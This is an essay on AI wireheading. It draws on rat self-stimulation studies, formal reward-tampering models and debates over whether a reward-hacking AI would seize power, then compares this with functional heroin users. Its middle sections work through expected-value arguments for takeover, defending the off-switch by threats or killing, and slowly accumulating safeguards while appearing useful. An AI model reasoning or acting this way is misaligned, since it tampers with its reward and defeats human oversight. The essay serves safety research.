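# Far-sighted wireheading in AI: drug addiction, discounting and the risk of catastrophe

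## What wireheading is and why its danger is disputed

Wireheading means getting reward by controlling the reward signal itself, instead of doing the work the signal is meant to reward. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. AI researchers now use it for a machine that takes control of the signal its makers use to train or steer it. They disagree about whether such a machine would then become passive and harmless or seize enough power that nobody could ever cut off its reward.

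### The rats

In 1953 Peter Milner, a graduate student in Montreal, taught James Olds, a psychologist with a new doctorate from Harvard, to implant electrodes in rats. The discovery began when Olds aimed his first electrode at the midbrain and accidentally placed it well forward of there, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). He gave the rat half a second of current each time it entered one corner of its enclosure. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1970), Olds recalled that after the first pulse the rat wandered off, circled and came back, and that after the second it came back sooner.

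In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) measured the effect by putting rats in a Skinner box, a small cage with a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press sent a brief pulse into the rat's brain, and for the next thirty minutes the lever did nothing. If a rat pressed more with the current on than off, the pulse was a reward.

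Reported press rates differ widely. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), by Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, quotes 1,920 an hour from the 1954 paper. In a passage reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds described an animal that pressed about every five seconds, or about 720 times an hour. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Much of the variation comes from the electrode's position. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain and as many as 7,000 in part of the midbrain, compared with about five once a rat had got used to a pedal that did nothing. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But at some sites, at least, rats could be sated. One with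 its electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in a whole day when the current was always available.

The documented finding is that a rat will skip its only meal of the day for brain stimulation. Olds (1970) gave rats 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough for a meal that would keep them healthy. When he offered them stimulation in the same box, they gave up food almost entirely, and they would have died had the experimenter not stepped in. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, had already tested the same conflict between stimulation and food in hungry animals. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, repeats without qualification the best-known version of the story, in which the rats starved to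 death. Moynihan and Sandberg trace that version to rumour: no rat died in the original experiments, although a 1971 study did seem to show rats starving themselves for the stimulation.

These animals were alert enough to learn mazes to reach the current, cross a grid that shocked their feet, and press one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second pedal that worked the electrode. The review *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains that later research interprets such lever pressing as a sign of "wanting", which need not involve pleasure, so the rats may not have been in bliss. The starving rats plainly lacked foresight. A rat that chose by the total stimulation it would receive over its life would have eaten during its 45 minutes, because death would end the stimulation.

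### From rats to machines

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story, "Death by Ecstasy". The word fits Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules and goals in search of interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy retells two of its failures. In one, Eurisko altered its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by shutting itself off for the night. In the other, a rule earned a very high rating by doing nothing except looking for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

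The modern discussion centres on reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by giving it a number, called the reward, after it acts and strengthening whatever behaviour led to high rewards. In 2011 Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward, before they reach it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says the box is precisely analogous, for reinforcement learning agents, to the rat's lever.

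Writers often stretch the word "wireheading" to cover any program that collects reward without doing its job. Moynihan and Sandberg apply it to an AI player in a boat-racing game that skidded in circles picking up bonus items and never finished the course. The paper *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines the term more narrowly. It uses "reward hacking" for exploiting any badly specified reward, and "wireheading" for the subset of cases in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. By that definition, the boat-racing player was reward hacking but not wireheading, because the score counter worked as designed. The distinction matters in practice because a better scoring rule would have fixed the player's behavior, but no scoring rule helps if an agent can set its own score.

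### A robot that counts blue pixels

An agent's *reward channel* is the physical or software path by which reward reaches it. For example, a robot might have the job of painting a fence blue. Once a second, a small program counts the blue pixels in the image from its 1,000-pixel camera and passes the total to the robot's learning software as the reward. The reward channel here consists of the lens, the sensor, the counting program and the memory that holds the total.

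*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the reward channel formally, using chess as an example. A judge issues an inner reward ř, which is 1 if the agent wins, −1 if it loses and 0 otherwise. The agent observes only r = d(ř), where d represents any change to the reward before it reaches the agent. If the channel works properly, d(ř) = ř. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, then d(ř) = 1 for every ř, and the agent receives the same reward whether it wins or loses.

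A *reward maximiser* is an agent that chooses actions by the future reward it expects to receive, whatever produces that reward. Suppose that honest painting keeps an average of 300 blue pixels in view, while taping a blue card over the lens gives 1,000. A reward-maximising robot tapes up the card. If it can access the program that counts the pixels, it can get even more reward by making the program report a million. Nothing in its calculation counts against doing so, because it treats the rule that turns a scene into a number as another part of the world it can change.

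A *utility maximiser* ranks states of the world by its present goals, so it also judges a change of goals by its present ones. Suppose the robot's goal is to maximise the square metres of blue fence. A day of painting yields 20 and a day behind the card yields 0, so the robot leaves the card alone. It would also refuse an edit that made it score every state of the world at a million, though a reward maximiser would accept one. The robot predicts that the edit would leave it idle beside a bare fence, an outcome worth 0 by its present goal.

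Hibbard reasons the same way about methamphetamine. He does not take it because he foresees that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

This protection depends on the goal. A utility maximiser whose goal was "many blue pixels in the camera image" would tape up the card, although it would still refuse an edit that made it count red pixels instead. Training by reward also doesn't guarantee a reward maximiser. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem*, an online essay on wireheading, expects training to leave an AI with some other goal that was correlated with reward during training. Anyone judging a particular system has to find out which kind of agent it is, and can't do so from the training method alone.

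### How much the future counts

Guarding a reward channel takes effort now and brings benefits later, so it matters how much weight an agent gives to future reward. Agents usually set this weight with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 due in ten steps counts as 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a much steeper rule that halves the weight at every step, so the same reward counts as about 0.1.

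The *effective horizon*, the stretch of future that carries most of the weight, is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.9 that is 10 steps, which hold about 65% of the weight of the whole future. For γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps. We can't judge how far ahead a machine looks from γ alone, because that also depends on the length of a step. If a step is one second, 1,000 steps last about 17 minutes, and if a step is one day, they last nearly three years.

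*Hyperbolic discounting* instead values a reward A at delay D as A/(1+kD), where k sets how steeply value falls. If k is 1 per day, an agent choosing between 50 today and 80 tomorrow values the 80 at 80/2 = 40, so it takes the 50. If both rewards are ten days further off, their values are 50/11, about 4.5, and 80/12, about 6.7. The agent now prefers to wait for the 80, but ten days later it will reverse its choice. An agent with a fixed γ never does this, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, however long the delay already is.

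A *takeover* occurs when an agent gains enough power that people can no longer switch it off or correct it. A *far-sighted* agent has an effective horizon that is long compared with the time a takeover would need. A *myopic* agent gives no weight to anything after a short fixed period.

### The stupefied wirehead and the calculating one

On the reassuring view, an AI clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to find the shortcut. An AI built to maximize its count of paperclips could raise that count further, sooner and at less risk by editing its memory than by turning the solar system into paperclips. *The Lebowski Theorem* takes its title from the joking name for this argument, which refers to the idle hero of a film. According to the theorem, no superintelligence will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. A post titled *Artificial intelligence wireheading* describes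 the expected result as an AI that "bricks" itself, so that it ignores commands and has no interest in doing anything else. This is similar to Eurisko's idle nights. The AI's owners lose a product, switch it off and try another design.

On the alarming view, an agent that takes the same shortcut has reason to protect its reward. It may be at maximum reward today and at zero next week, because people switch off an AI that has stopped working. A reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* compares an AI that simply hacks its reward, and gets a few days of it, with one that first builds another AI to secure the supply and can stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. Nick Bostrom, as Moynihan and Sandberg report, conjectures that a wireheaded superintelligence might put all its ability into "reducing the risk of future disruption" of its reward. Yampolskiy's scenarios include the extreme version, in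 which the system subdues or kills everyone who might interfere with its reward channel.

Much of the argument between the two camps overlooks AIs that would wirehead. According to *The Lebowski Theorem*, most alignment researchers reject the reassuring view because they think a capable AI would know its real goal and decline to wirehead. That reasoning applies to a utility maximiser with a well-aimed goal, but not to a reward maximiser, which will take the shortcut. The danger from a reward maximiser depends on whether it keeps planning afterwards and how much weight it gives to later reward.

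*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* takes a position between the camps. It proposes that developers give a reward-seeking AI the high scores it wants for as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. An AI guaranteed those scores would have little to gain from a risky revolt. The essay concedes that this approach fails once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, since such an AI could take control with little risk of losing what it has.

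Which picture fits a given agent depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Does the agent still predict and plan once it controls its reward, and would its plans lead to a takeover?
2. Do people who take heroin for years lose the ability to plan? The telling case is the *functional user*, a person who takes an opioid regularly for a long time and keeps up work, family and health.
3. Which of the things that restrain or disable a drug user would also restrain or disable a machine?
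4. How steeply must an agent discount the future before seizing power stops being worth the trouble?
5. Would an agent that starts out short-sighted stay that way?
6. What would a *partial wirehead* do, an agent that controls some of its reward, or wireheads some of the time, while other goals still guide it?
7. What have existing AI systems done when their own reward was within reach?

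## Why a wirehead that plans ahead might seize power

A wirehead has a reason to seize power only if it still prefers some futures to others, as it would if it expected to keep its reward in some and lose it in others. If it expects the same reward whatever happens, it has no reason to stop someone from unplugging it. Which kind of wirehead an agent becomes depends mostly on what it altered to get the reward.

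### What the agent altered

*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* attributes the Lebowski theorem to a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and pairs it with a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In Lem's version, a smart enough machine chooses whichever is easier, doing its task or getting out of it. Even his idle machine, the "mimicretin", does some work to protect its idleness by pretending to be stupid so that people will leave it in peace for good.

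In 2019 an online debate treated the theorem as a serious claim about safety. The opening argument was that hackable rewards are a safeguard. An AI in training takes the easiest route to reward, and if that route is tampering, it has no need to get any smarter. Making rewards harder to hack would then remove the safeguard, and the AIs that kept getting smarter would be the dangerous ones.

The main reply was that a superintelligent AI would want to protect its hacked signal from its operators, and could be sure of it only by taking control of everything around it. An AI that didn't protect itself would soon be replaced, so the valve would only delay the problem. A third participant thought it would be easier for the AI to alter its own forecasts to show a 100% chance of survival, and then stop worrying.

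These arguments apply to different agents, as three versions of the blue-pixel robot show.

The first robot seizes an outside reward channel by taping a blue card over its lens, without changing anything inside itself. Its software still predicts reward second by second, and predicts a drop if someone takes the card away. Plans that keep people away from the card therefore score higher than plans that don't. The protection argument applies fully to this robot, as the participant who had proposed altering the forecasts conceded.

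The second robot rewrites its reward function, the program that turns an image into a reward, so that it always returns a million. The robot adds up reward over time, collecting a million for each second it runs and nothing once someone unplugs it, so a plan that keeps it running for a year scores higher than one that keeps it running for a week. The same participant thought the rest of the world would no longer matter to this robot, since nothing out there could change the number. That would be true only if the rewrite also changed the part of its software that compares plans, so that waiting to be unplugged scored as well as any other plan.

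The third robot edits its expectations. Afterwards it would guard nothing, because it would foresee no threat. This may well be easier than taking over the world, but a reward maximiser that plans ahead has no motive to do it, because it judges the edit by its current expectations. It expects people to unplug the over-confident robot at least as often as the cautious one, so it expects no extra reward from the edit. Rewriting the reward function easily passes the same test, because the robot currently expects that change to bring more reward.

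An agent might still disable itself by accident. A program that doesn't represent itself as part of the world could notice that a number in a computer's memory tracks its reward, raise it, and break its own planner in the process. This case best fits the Lebowski theorem, but it requires an agent that doesn't understand what it is editing, so it offers little reassurance about very capable agents.

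Designers of safer agents use a similar division. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. For the first problem, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) recommends "current-RF optimization", in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. A robot built this way gains nothing by making its program return a million, because it judges that plan by its present program, which counts pixels. It would still tape up the card, since that program counts the card's pixels too.

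### From delusion to survival

The temptation to wirehead gives an agent a reason to seize power only if there are later rewards that it could lose. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* derives the temptation in a setting where the agent takes one action and receives one reward, so a wirehead there has no later reward to protect.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) added both. Its reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of future steps. The agent may have access to the delusion box.

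The first step is to work out when the agent will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work.

1. Using the box brings at least P × 1 per step, because a real box can deliver the maximum reward every time.
2. Not using it brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The second term generously supposes that a world with no box in it pays the maximum for honest work.
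3. The first quantity is larger than the second once P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The fence-painting robot earns 300 of a possible 1,000 pixels, so r̄ is 0.3 and it will use the box by the time it is about 59% sure the box works. If honest work earned a reward of 0.9, the robot might wait until it was 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but an agent that keeps gathering evidence will still switch.

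Up to this point the agent is immortal and risks nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the world, where other things can overwrite it. They compared this agent with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 at every other step. In the simple case they considered, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the delusion box to output 0. The original program sets the box to 1 and gets full reward until the simpleton replaces it, after which the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets full reward at exactly those steps where the survival agent would score 1. Since both look equally far ahead, the same plan is best for both, and a perfect reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves as if its only goal were to stay intact.

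The result applies to an agent that already knows how its world works, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. It also shows that the agent will try to survive, but not how. For a related agent looking for somewhere safe to use its box, they list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach safety. A survival agent can even be timid. In one of their examples, a certain action deletes the agent's program for a single step, and after enough experience the agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become harmless. An agent like this might avoid a revolt against humanity because the outcome would be so uncertain.

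The paper compares wireheading with drug use, but notes that the reward-maximising agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. It can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still plan. Two other agents in the paper, one that wants to see a particular goal achieved and one that wants to predict its observations correctly, have to replace what they see with something false. They then can't see danger approaching, which makes them much easier to switch off.

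### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent would become confident enough in the box to use it. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out how an advanced agent might reach that confidence, and why the result could be fatal to everyone else. They explained the argument for general readers in The Conversation.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. All the agent's experience fits two hypotheses: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent works to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible.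 It can always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that the agent would outcompete humanity for energy and leave none for things like growing food.

The argument rests on six assumptions. The first four lead to the tampering and the last two to the takeover.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. These include hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
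2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. An agent built to be very pessimistic about the unfamiliar might never run the test.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer. A program that has only ever seen chessboards might have one, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler account of its world than one that includes a computer and its memory. An agent that works in the physical world has to model things like cameras anyway.
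4. The test is cheap. Holding up a piece of paper costs a few seconds of reward, which matters little to an agent with years ahead of it and a good deal to one with minutes.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions open to it can probably do it. Designers could try to break this assumption by sealing the agent and its operator in a room together.
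6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any contest it is possible to win, including a contest for the world's energy.

Several safety proposals try to make one of the argument's assumptions false. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses myopic agents, risk-averse agents and agents that learn by imitating people, among other topics.

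The sharpest criticism concerns the first assumption, or what Cohen and his colleagues draw from it. Critics accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from but doubt that it would care. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this case in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In his view, reward during training strengthens whatever thinking came before it, so an agent that was thinking about pizza may go on wanting pizza.

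One defence of the assumption starts with an agent that has to master an unfamiliar video game in fifty tries. It must work out what produces points and then do that, which amounts to pursuing reward whatever its deeper motive. An agent that does this well in every environment has learned to pursue reward in all of them. The dispute is still open. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner and thinks many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones do. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. That excludes agents that explicitly predict future reward and pick the action with the most, which are the kind that most need watching.

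A second criticism, which predates the paper, applies to the third and fourth assumptions. It comes from *AGI and Wireheading*, a 2020 exchange on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its approach to AI on the brain. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, imagined an AI that gets reward for earning money, with the reward stored at a particular memory address. Here too, two hypotheses fit all the AI's experience: "I get reward when I earn money" and "I get reward when the number at that address is high". But Byrnes expected the AI to learn about money first and come to want it. By the time it is clever enough to understand the memory address, it already predicts reward correctly, so it has no reason to revise what it wants. To test the second hypothesis, it would have to tamper with its memory, and an AI that wants money may foresee that tampering would stop it earning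 any.

Byrnes and Cohen's group start from almost the same set-up but expect opposite outcomes because they picture different agents. In the 2022 argument, the agent wants reward and is unsure what reward is, so an easy test is obviously worth running. In Byrnes's example, the agent already wants something else. He allowed that it might still wirehead by mistake, out of curiosity, or after a cosmic ray flipped the right bit, and that it would then want to do it again. He also thought that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward channel would wirehead at once. So an agent that encounters its reward channel early, or that plans by predicted reward from the start, seems much more likely to wirehead than one that encounters the channel after its goals have formed.

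Even if the argument about reward is wrong, an AI that wants money still has a reason to control its training process, since more training might change what it wants. That could also lead to a takeover, though the AI would not be a wirehead.

### What a takeover is worth

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why an agent still has something to gain once its reward is at the maximum. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can still make itself more certain that there really are ten, which it always judges better than stopping. Similarly, a wirehead whose reward can't go above 1 can use more resources to raise the probability of keeping the reward it has.

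Suppose a wirehead gets a reward of 1 each day until someone shuts it down, and values all days equally. If the daily chance of shutdown is p, its expected total reward is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p. With a 1% daily chance of shutdown, that total is 100. If a takeover would cut the daily chance to 0.001%, its expected total afterwards would be 100,000.

Suppose a takeover attempt either succeeds at once or ends in immediate shutdown. If it succeeds with probability q, its expected value is q × 100,000, while leaving things alone is worth 100. By this calculation, the wirehead should attempt a takeover whenever q is above 0.1%, so it should try even with a 99.8% chance of failing.

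The threshold is the daily risk after a takeover divided by the daily risk without one, so it moves a great deal with the agent's present safety:

| Daily chance of shutdown without a takeover | Expected reward without a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.002% | 50,000 | 50% |

The example leaves out delay. If the agent spent 30 days preparing for the attempt, with no reward and the usual 1% daily risk, it would have about a 74% chance of surviving long enough to try, and the threshold would rise only slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.14%. Giving less weight to distant days could change the result far more.

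One commenter on the reading-group summary has the paperclip agent reason this way. If it tried to take over the planet, it might fail, but the people in the room might stop it even if it didn't try. If the second is more likely, it should try. So an agent that expects its operators to switch it off soon has very little to lose. This is the worst position to put a far-sighted wirehead in, and any AI that has visibly stopped doing its job is already in it.

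### Would cheap defences be enough?

The Numenta exchange began with the claim that an AI able to rewrite its own motives would be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". Byrnes replied by describing two men whose only goal is to understand the brain. The first reads neuroscience without stopping to eat or sleep and dies within days, much like the starving rats. The second charms investors, recruits good staff, steals secrets from rivals, and eats and sleeps well because his health serves the goal. Byrnes thought an AI with a single goal could behave like either man, depending on its design. The argument that a wirehead might seize power applies to an AI that behaves like the second.

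Another participant granted that a calculating AI would defend its off-switch, but thought this would take little effort. Drug addicts mostly hide their habit from people who might intervene, and put the rest of their effort into the drug. They seldom imprison or kill their families. An AI could similarly limit its defence to killing the first person who reached for the switch and threatening the rest. The participant argued that after perhaps dozens or hundreds of deaths, humanity would back off and leave it alone.

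This objection works well against the claim that a wirehead would wipe out humanity, but poorly against the claim that it would seize power. An AI that nobody dares to switch off has already taken over, even if it has no goals beyond keeping its electricity and being left alone. Hiding is the only defence in the objection that leaves people able to switch the AI off once they find out.

Byrnes answered that the AI wouldn't stop at easy defences, because it has nothing else to do. He compared it with a chess player, Alice, who is certain to win but whose opponent won't resign. She takes another pawn even if that only raises her chance of winning from 99.999% to 99.9991%, because it's her turn and the capture is her best move. Similarly, an AI that nobody currently plans to switch off would go on to consider power cuts, nuclear war, and the possibility that a clever human could switch it off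 in a way it hadn't thought of.

The comparison works for moves that are safe and use up no resources. Taking the pawn uses nothing Alice needs elsewhere, and she has to make some move anyway. A revolt is more like a risky sacrifice. If Alice already has a 99.999% chance of winning, she should take a gamble that would raise it to 99.9991% only if the gamble has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of losing her the game. The table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A wirehead that cuts its daily risk to 0.01% by hiding should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 10%, a hundred times the chance it needed before it hid.

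The objector replied that wiping out humanity would take time, energy and power, and that a sensible agent with two ways to reach the same end would choose the one that takes fewer resources. He added that if the AI were so much more capable than people, it would foresee any attempt to switch it off. This second point is stronger, because greater ability would make a takeover more likely to succeed but would also make the agent safer without one. Greater ability alone therefore doesn't determine whether a takeover would be worth attempting.

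The point about effort is weaker than it looks. Byrnes took it to mean laziness, and replied that an AI would be lazy only if someone programmed it to be. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* made a similar complaint about the words "bother" and "harder". Designers could build in some laziness by subtracting a little reward for each unit of energy the agent uses. When the remaining gain is one part in a million, even a tiny penalty would outweigh it. But the penalty reaches the agent through its reward channel, which a wirehead controls, so it would cancel the penalty along with everything else that lowered its reward. Only the things it can't edit would still constrain it: delay, the risk of failure, and resources that it can't use for two defences at once.

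Those drawbacks make small steps more attractive than open revolt. A backup generator, a second data centre and a few well-paid guards each cut the risk of shutdown slightly, and none looks like an act of war. A wirehead could keep taking such steps until nobody could switch it off, without ever taking a gamble like the one in the table. Its main difficulty would be that people might notice the pattern, so it would have reason to go slowly and seem useful in the meantime.

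Byrnes suggested that the accumulation could be stopped by building agents that find a good enough solution and then quit, but he didn't think anyone yet knew how to do this reliably. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal that, if training is going to produce a reward-seeker, developers should try to give it benign tastes that they can satisfy. The ten-paperclip agent shows why this is demanding. Its goal was only ten paperclips, but it kept going because it always sought more certainty that it had them. A satisfiable wirehead would have to accept some fixed chance of keeping its reward, such as 99%, without trying to increase it.

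## What long-term heroin users show

At least some long-term users of heroin and morphine hold demanding jobs and plan carefully for years. Nobody knows what share of users manage this, and a reliable supply seems to make it much easier. These users are relevant to wireheading because both drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, and people who expect a wirehead to be harmless often picture a drug addict who cares only about the next dose.

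### A surgeon on morphine

William Halsted (1852–1922) was the first professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In late 1884, as a young surgeon in New York, he and some colleagues tested cocaine on themselves as a local anaesthetic and became addicted. Halsted then took morphine to treat his cocaine addiction and became addicted to morphine too.

The evidence that Halsted kept taking morphine comes mainly from two colleagues, whose accounts conflict. *More relevant facts and analyses on Halsted's addiction and its consequences* (Wright and Schachar, 2020) reprints both. The physician William Osler believed Halsted had recovered when he recommended him as the hospital's full surgeon in 1890. About six months later, Osler saw Halsted in a severe chill and realised he was still taking the drug. Halsted confided that he had never managed to get below three grains a day, or about 195 milligrams.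 Osler wrote that on that dose "he could do his work comfortably". William Welch, a former dean of the medical school, reportedly said shortly before his own death that Halsted only had occasional relapses, always left town for them, and came back to confess. Osler's account is more detailed and comes from his own talks with Halsted, while Welch's is second-hand. Daily use in the early 1890s therefore seems likely, but how long it continued is much less certain.

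Halsted was clearly productive. He directed his training programme for 33 years, and its 17 residents and 55 assistant residents included many of the next generation's leading surgeons. The programme became the model for surgical training across North America. He also did more than anyone to replace fast, showy operating with a slow style that limited tissue damage and blood loss.

The addiction still harmed Halsted. He had been bold and sociable in New York but became a recluse in Baltimore, and in 1895–96 he disappeared for five or six months and ignored the trustees' efforts to bring him back. Wright and Schachar argue that he designed his programme partly to hide his habit. A senior resident did much of the operating and teaching, so few people observed Halsted closely and the service didn't depend on his being at his best. Their argument is circumstantial, since he also borrowed heavily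 from German hospitals. If they are right, Halsted spent years building an institution that protected his morphine use.

Halsted also had advantages that few users share: a private income, easy access to the hospital's morphine, and at least two powerful colleagues who kept his secret. His case shows that a long-term user can sustain planning, but not that long-term users usually do.

### Heroin users with jobs

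*Evidence for controlled heroin use?* (Shewan and Dalgarno, 2005) reports on 126 heroin users studied in Glasgow in the late 1990s. None had ever had specialist treatment for any drug, including alcohol, or been to prison. All had used opiates at least ten times in each of the previous two years, and on average they had been taking heroin for seven years.

*Evidence For Controlled Heroin Use?*, a university press release, reports that 74% of the 126 users had jobs, 11% were full-time students and 15% were unemployed. More than a quarter worked in the top two occupational classes. Nobody died during the study, and about 30% reported health problems related to drugs, mostly too minor to need a doctor. 15% said heroin had caused trouble in their families. Almost 60% said it had harmed their work or education at some point, but only two people had lost a job over it.

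These people were clearly able to run their lives, but many of them may not have been dependent on heroin, since ten times a year is less than once a month. The entry rules also excluded anyone whose use had led to prison or treatment, which removed many of the worst outcomes. The study can therefore show that controlled use exists, but not how often heroin users achieve it.

People also dropped out. According to Dalgarno's *In the absence of hard data* (2018), the project first interviewed 176 people and completed all three planned interviews, over 36 months, with 126. He doesn't report how the other 50 fared. The size of the follow-up sample is also uncertain, because the press release counts six people who entered treatment as 7% of it, which implies a sample of about 86.

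In 2013 Dalgarno tried to find the group again and compare their medical records with those of other people. More than fifteen men replied within ten days. Three users now in treatment were willing to take part, but everyone else refused to sign a consent form. They feared signing would amount to a confession, and that they could lose their jobs or marriages if they were exposed. Some worried the rules on confidentiality might change.

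Because they refused, nobody knows what heroin did to their health in the long run. But their refusal also suggests foresight, since they were thinking years ahead when they turned down a harmless-looking form over a possible change in the rules. Some of them may have given up heroin by the time they refused, so this is only weak evidence about current users.

An English study came closer to studying functional users. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *User perceptions of occasional and controlled heroin use* describes "controlled dependent users", who would go into withdrawal if they stopped but whose use causes few problems. The researchers surveyed 123 people online and interviewed 51. The participants volunteered and judged for themselves whether they were dependent and whether heroin was causing them problems, so the study probably makes controlled use look easier than it is.

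To explain how people keep control, the psychiatrist Norman Zinberg argued in *Drug, Set, and Setting* (1984) that three things influence how someone uses a drug: its chemistry, the person's expectations and state of mind ("set"), and their social surroundings ("setting"). Controlled users tend to follow rules about when, where and with whom they take the drug. ISSUP's *Vietnam veterans studies* links Zinberg's interest in the subject to a much larger test of what happens when the setting changes.

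### How common is controlled use?

In 1971 the US government feared that thousands of soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted to heroin, and it asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. According to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016), her team drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September and added 450 who had tested positive for opiates before leaving Vietnam. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months later and checked the answers against urine tests and army records.

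In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After their return, 10% used heroin at all and just under 1% became addicted again.

That last figure is a share of all the veterans, most of whom had never been addicted, though people often misread it as the relapse rate among addicts. *What the infamous heroin study said* quotes Robins's figure for the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, 12% of whom relapsed into addiction within three years. Almost half of the previously addicted men used heroin again at least once, and about a quarter used it regularly, so roughly half of those who went back to regular use did not become addicted again.

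This may be the best available estimate of how often controlled use occurs, because Robins, unlike the Glasgow researchers, didn't select people who were coping well. But it covers only three years. It also concerns young men whose heroin use in Vietnam had mostly lasted less than a year, so it can't show how many people could keep up regular use for a decade.

The veterans also paid attention to consequences. Even in Vietnam, they generally used heroin behind the lines or on leave and avoided it in the field. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost about $6 a day, while a street bag in the United States cost $20 and was less than 10% pure. Most of the men could still get heroin easily after they came home, but they told interviewers they were afraid of addiction, illness, arrest and their families' disapproval.

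Giving up heroin didn't always mean recovering, however. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had a serious problem with alcohol, and the former heroin users were especially likely to have one.

Doctors see much worse outcomes, largely because they see a different group of users. Earlier American studies found that more than 90% of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year, and the few re-addicted veterans who sought treatment did just as badly. Heyman (2017) finds that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years. If so, people still dependent after twenty years are unusual, but clinics see far more of them than of people who stopped on their own.

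*33 Year Follow up of Narcotics Addicts* (2001) tracked a group of Californian addicts through repeated cycles of abstinence and relapse, and the number of deaths rose steadily. The survivors who stayed off heroin were more likely to have jobs, but abstinence may have helped them find work, or work may have helped them abstain. Because of the deaths, a researcher who interviews people after thirty years of heroin use meets only the survivors, who will look healthier and more careful than the group that started.

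None of these studies measures how common functional use is. Dalgarno believes a large group of people lies between abstainers and problem users, but he includes users of every illegal drug in it and calls his account of them largely educated guesswork.

### How steeply users discount the future

Psychologists measure one part of planning by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They can estimate *k*, the steepness of a person's hyperbolic discounting, from a series of these choices.

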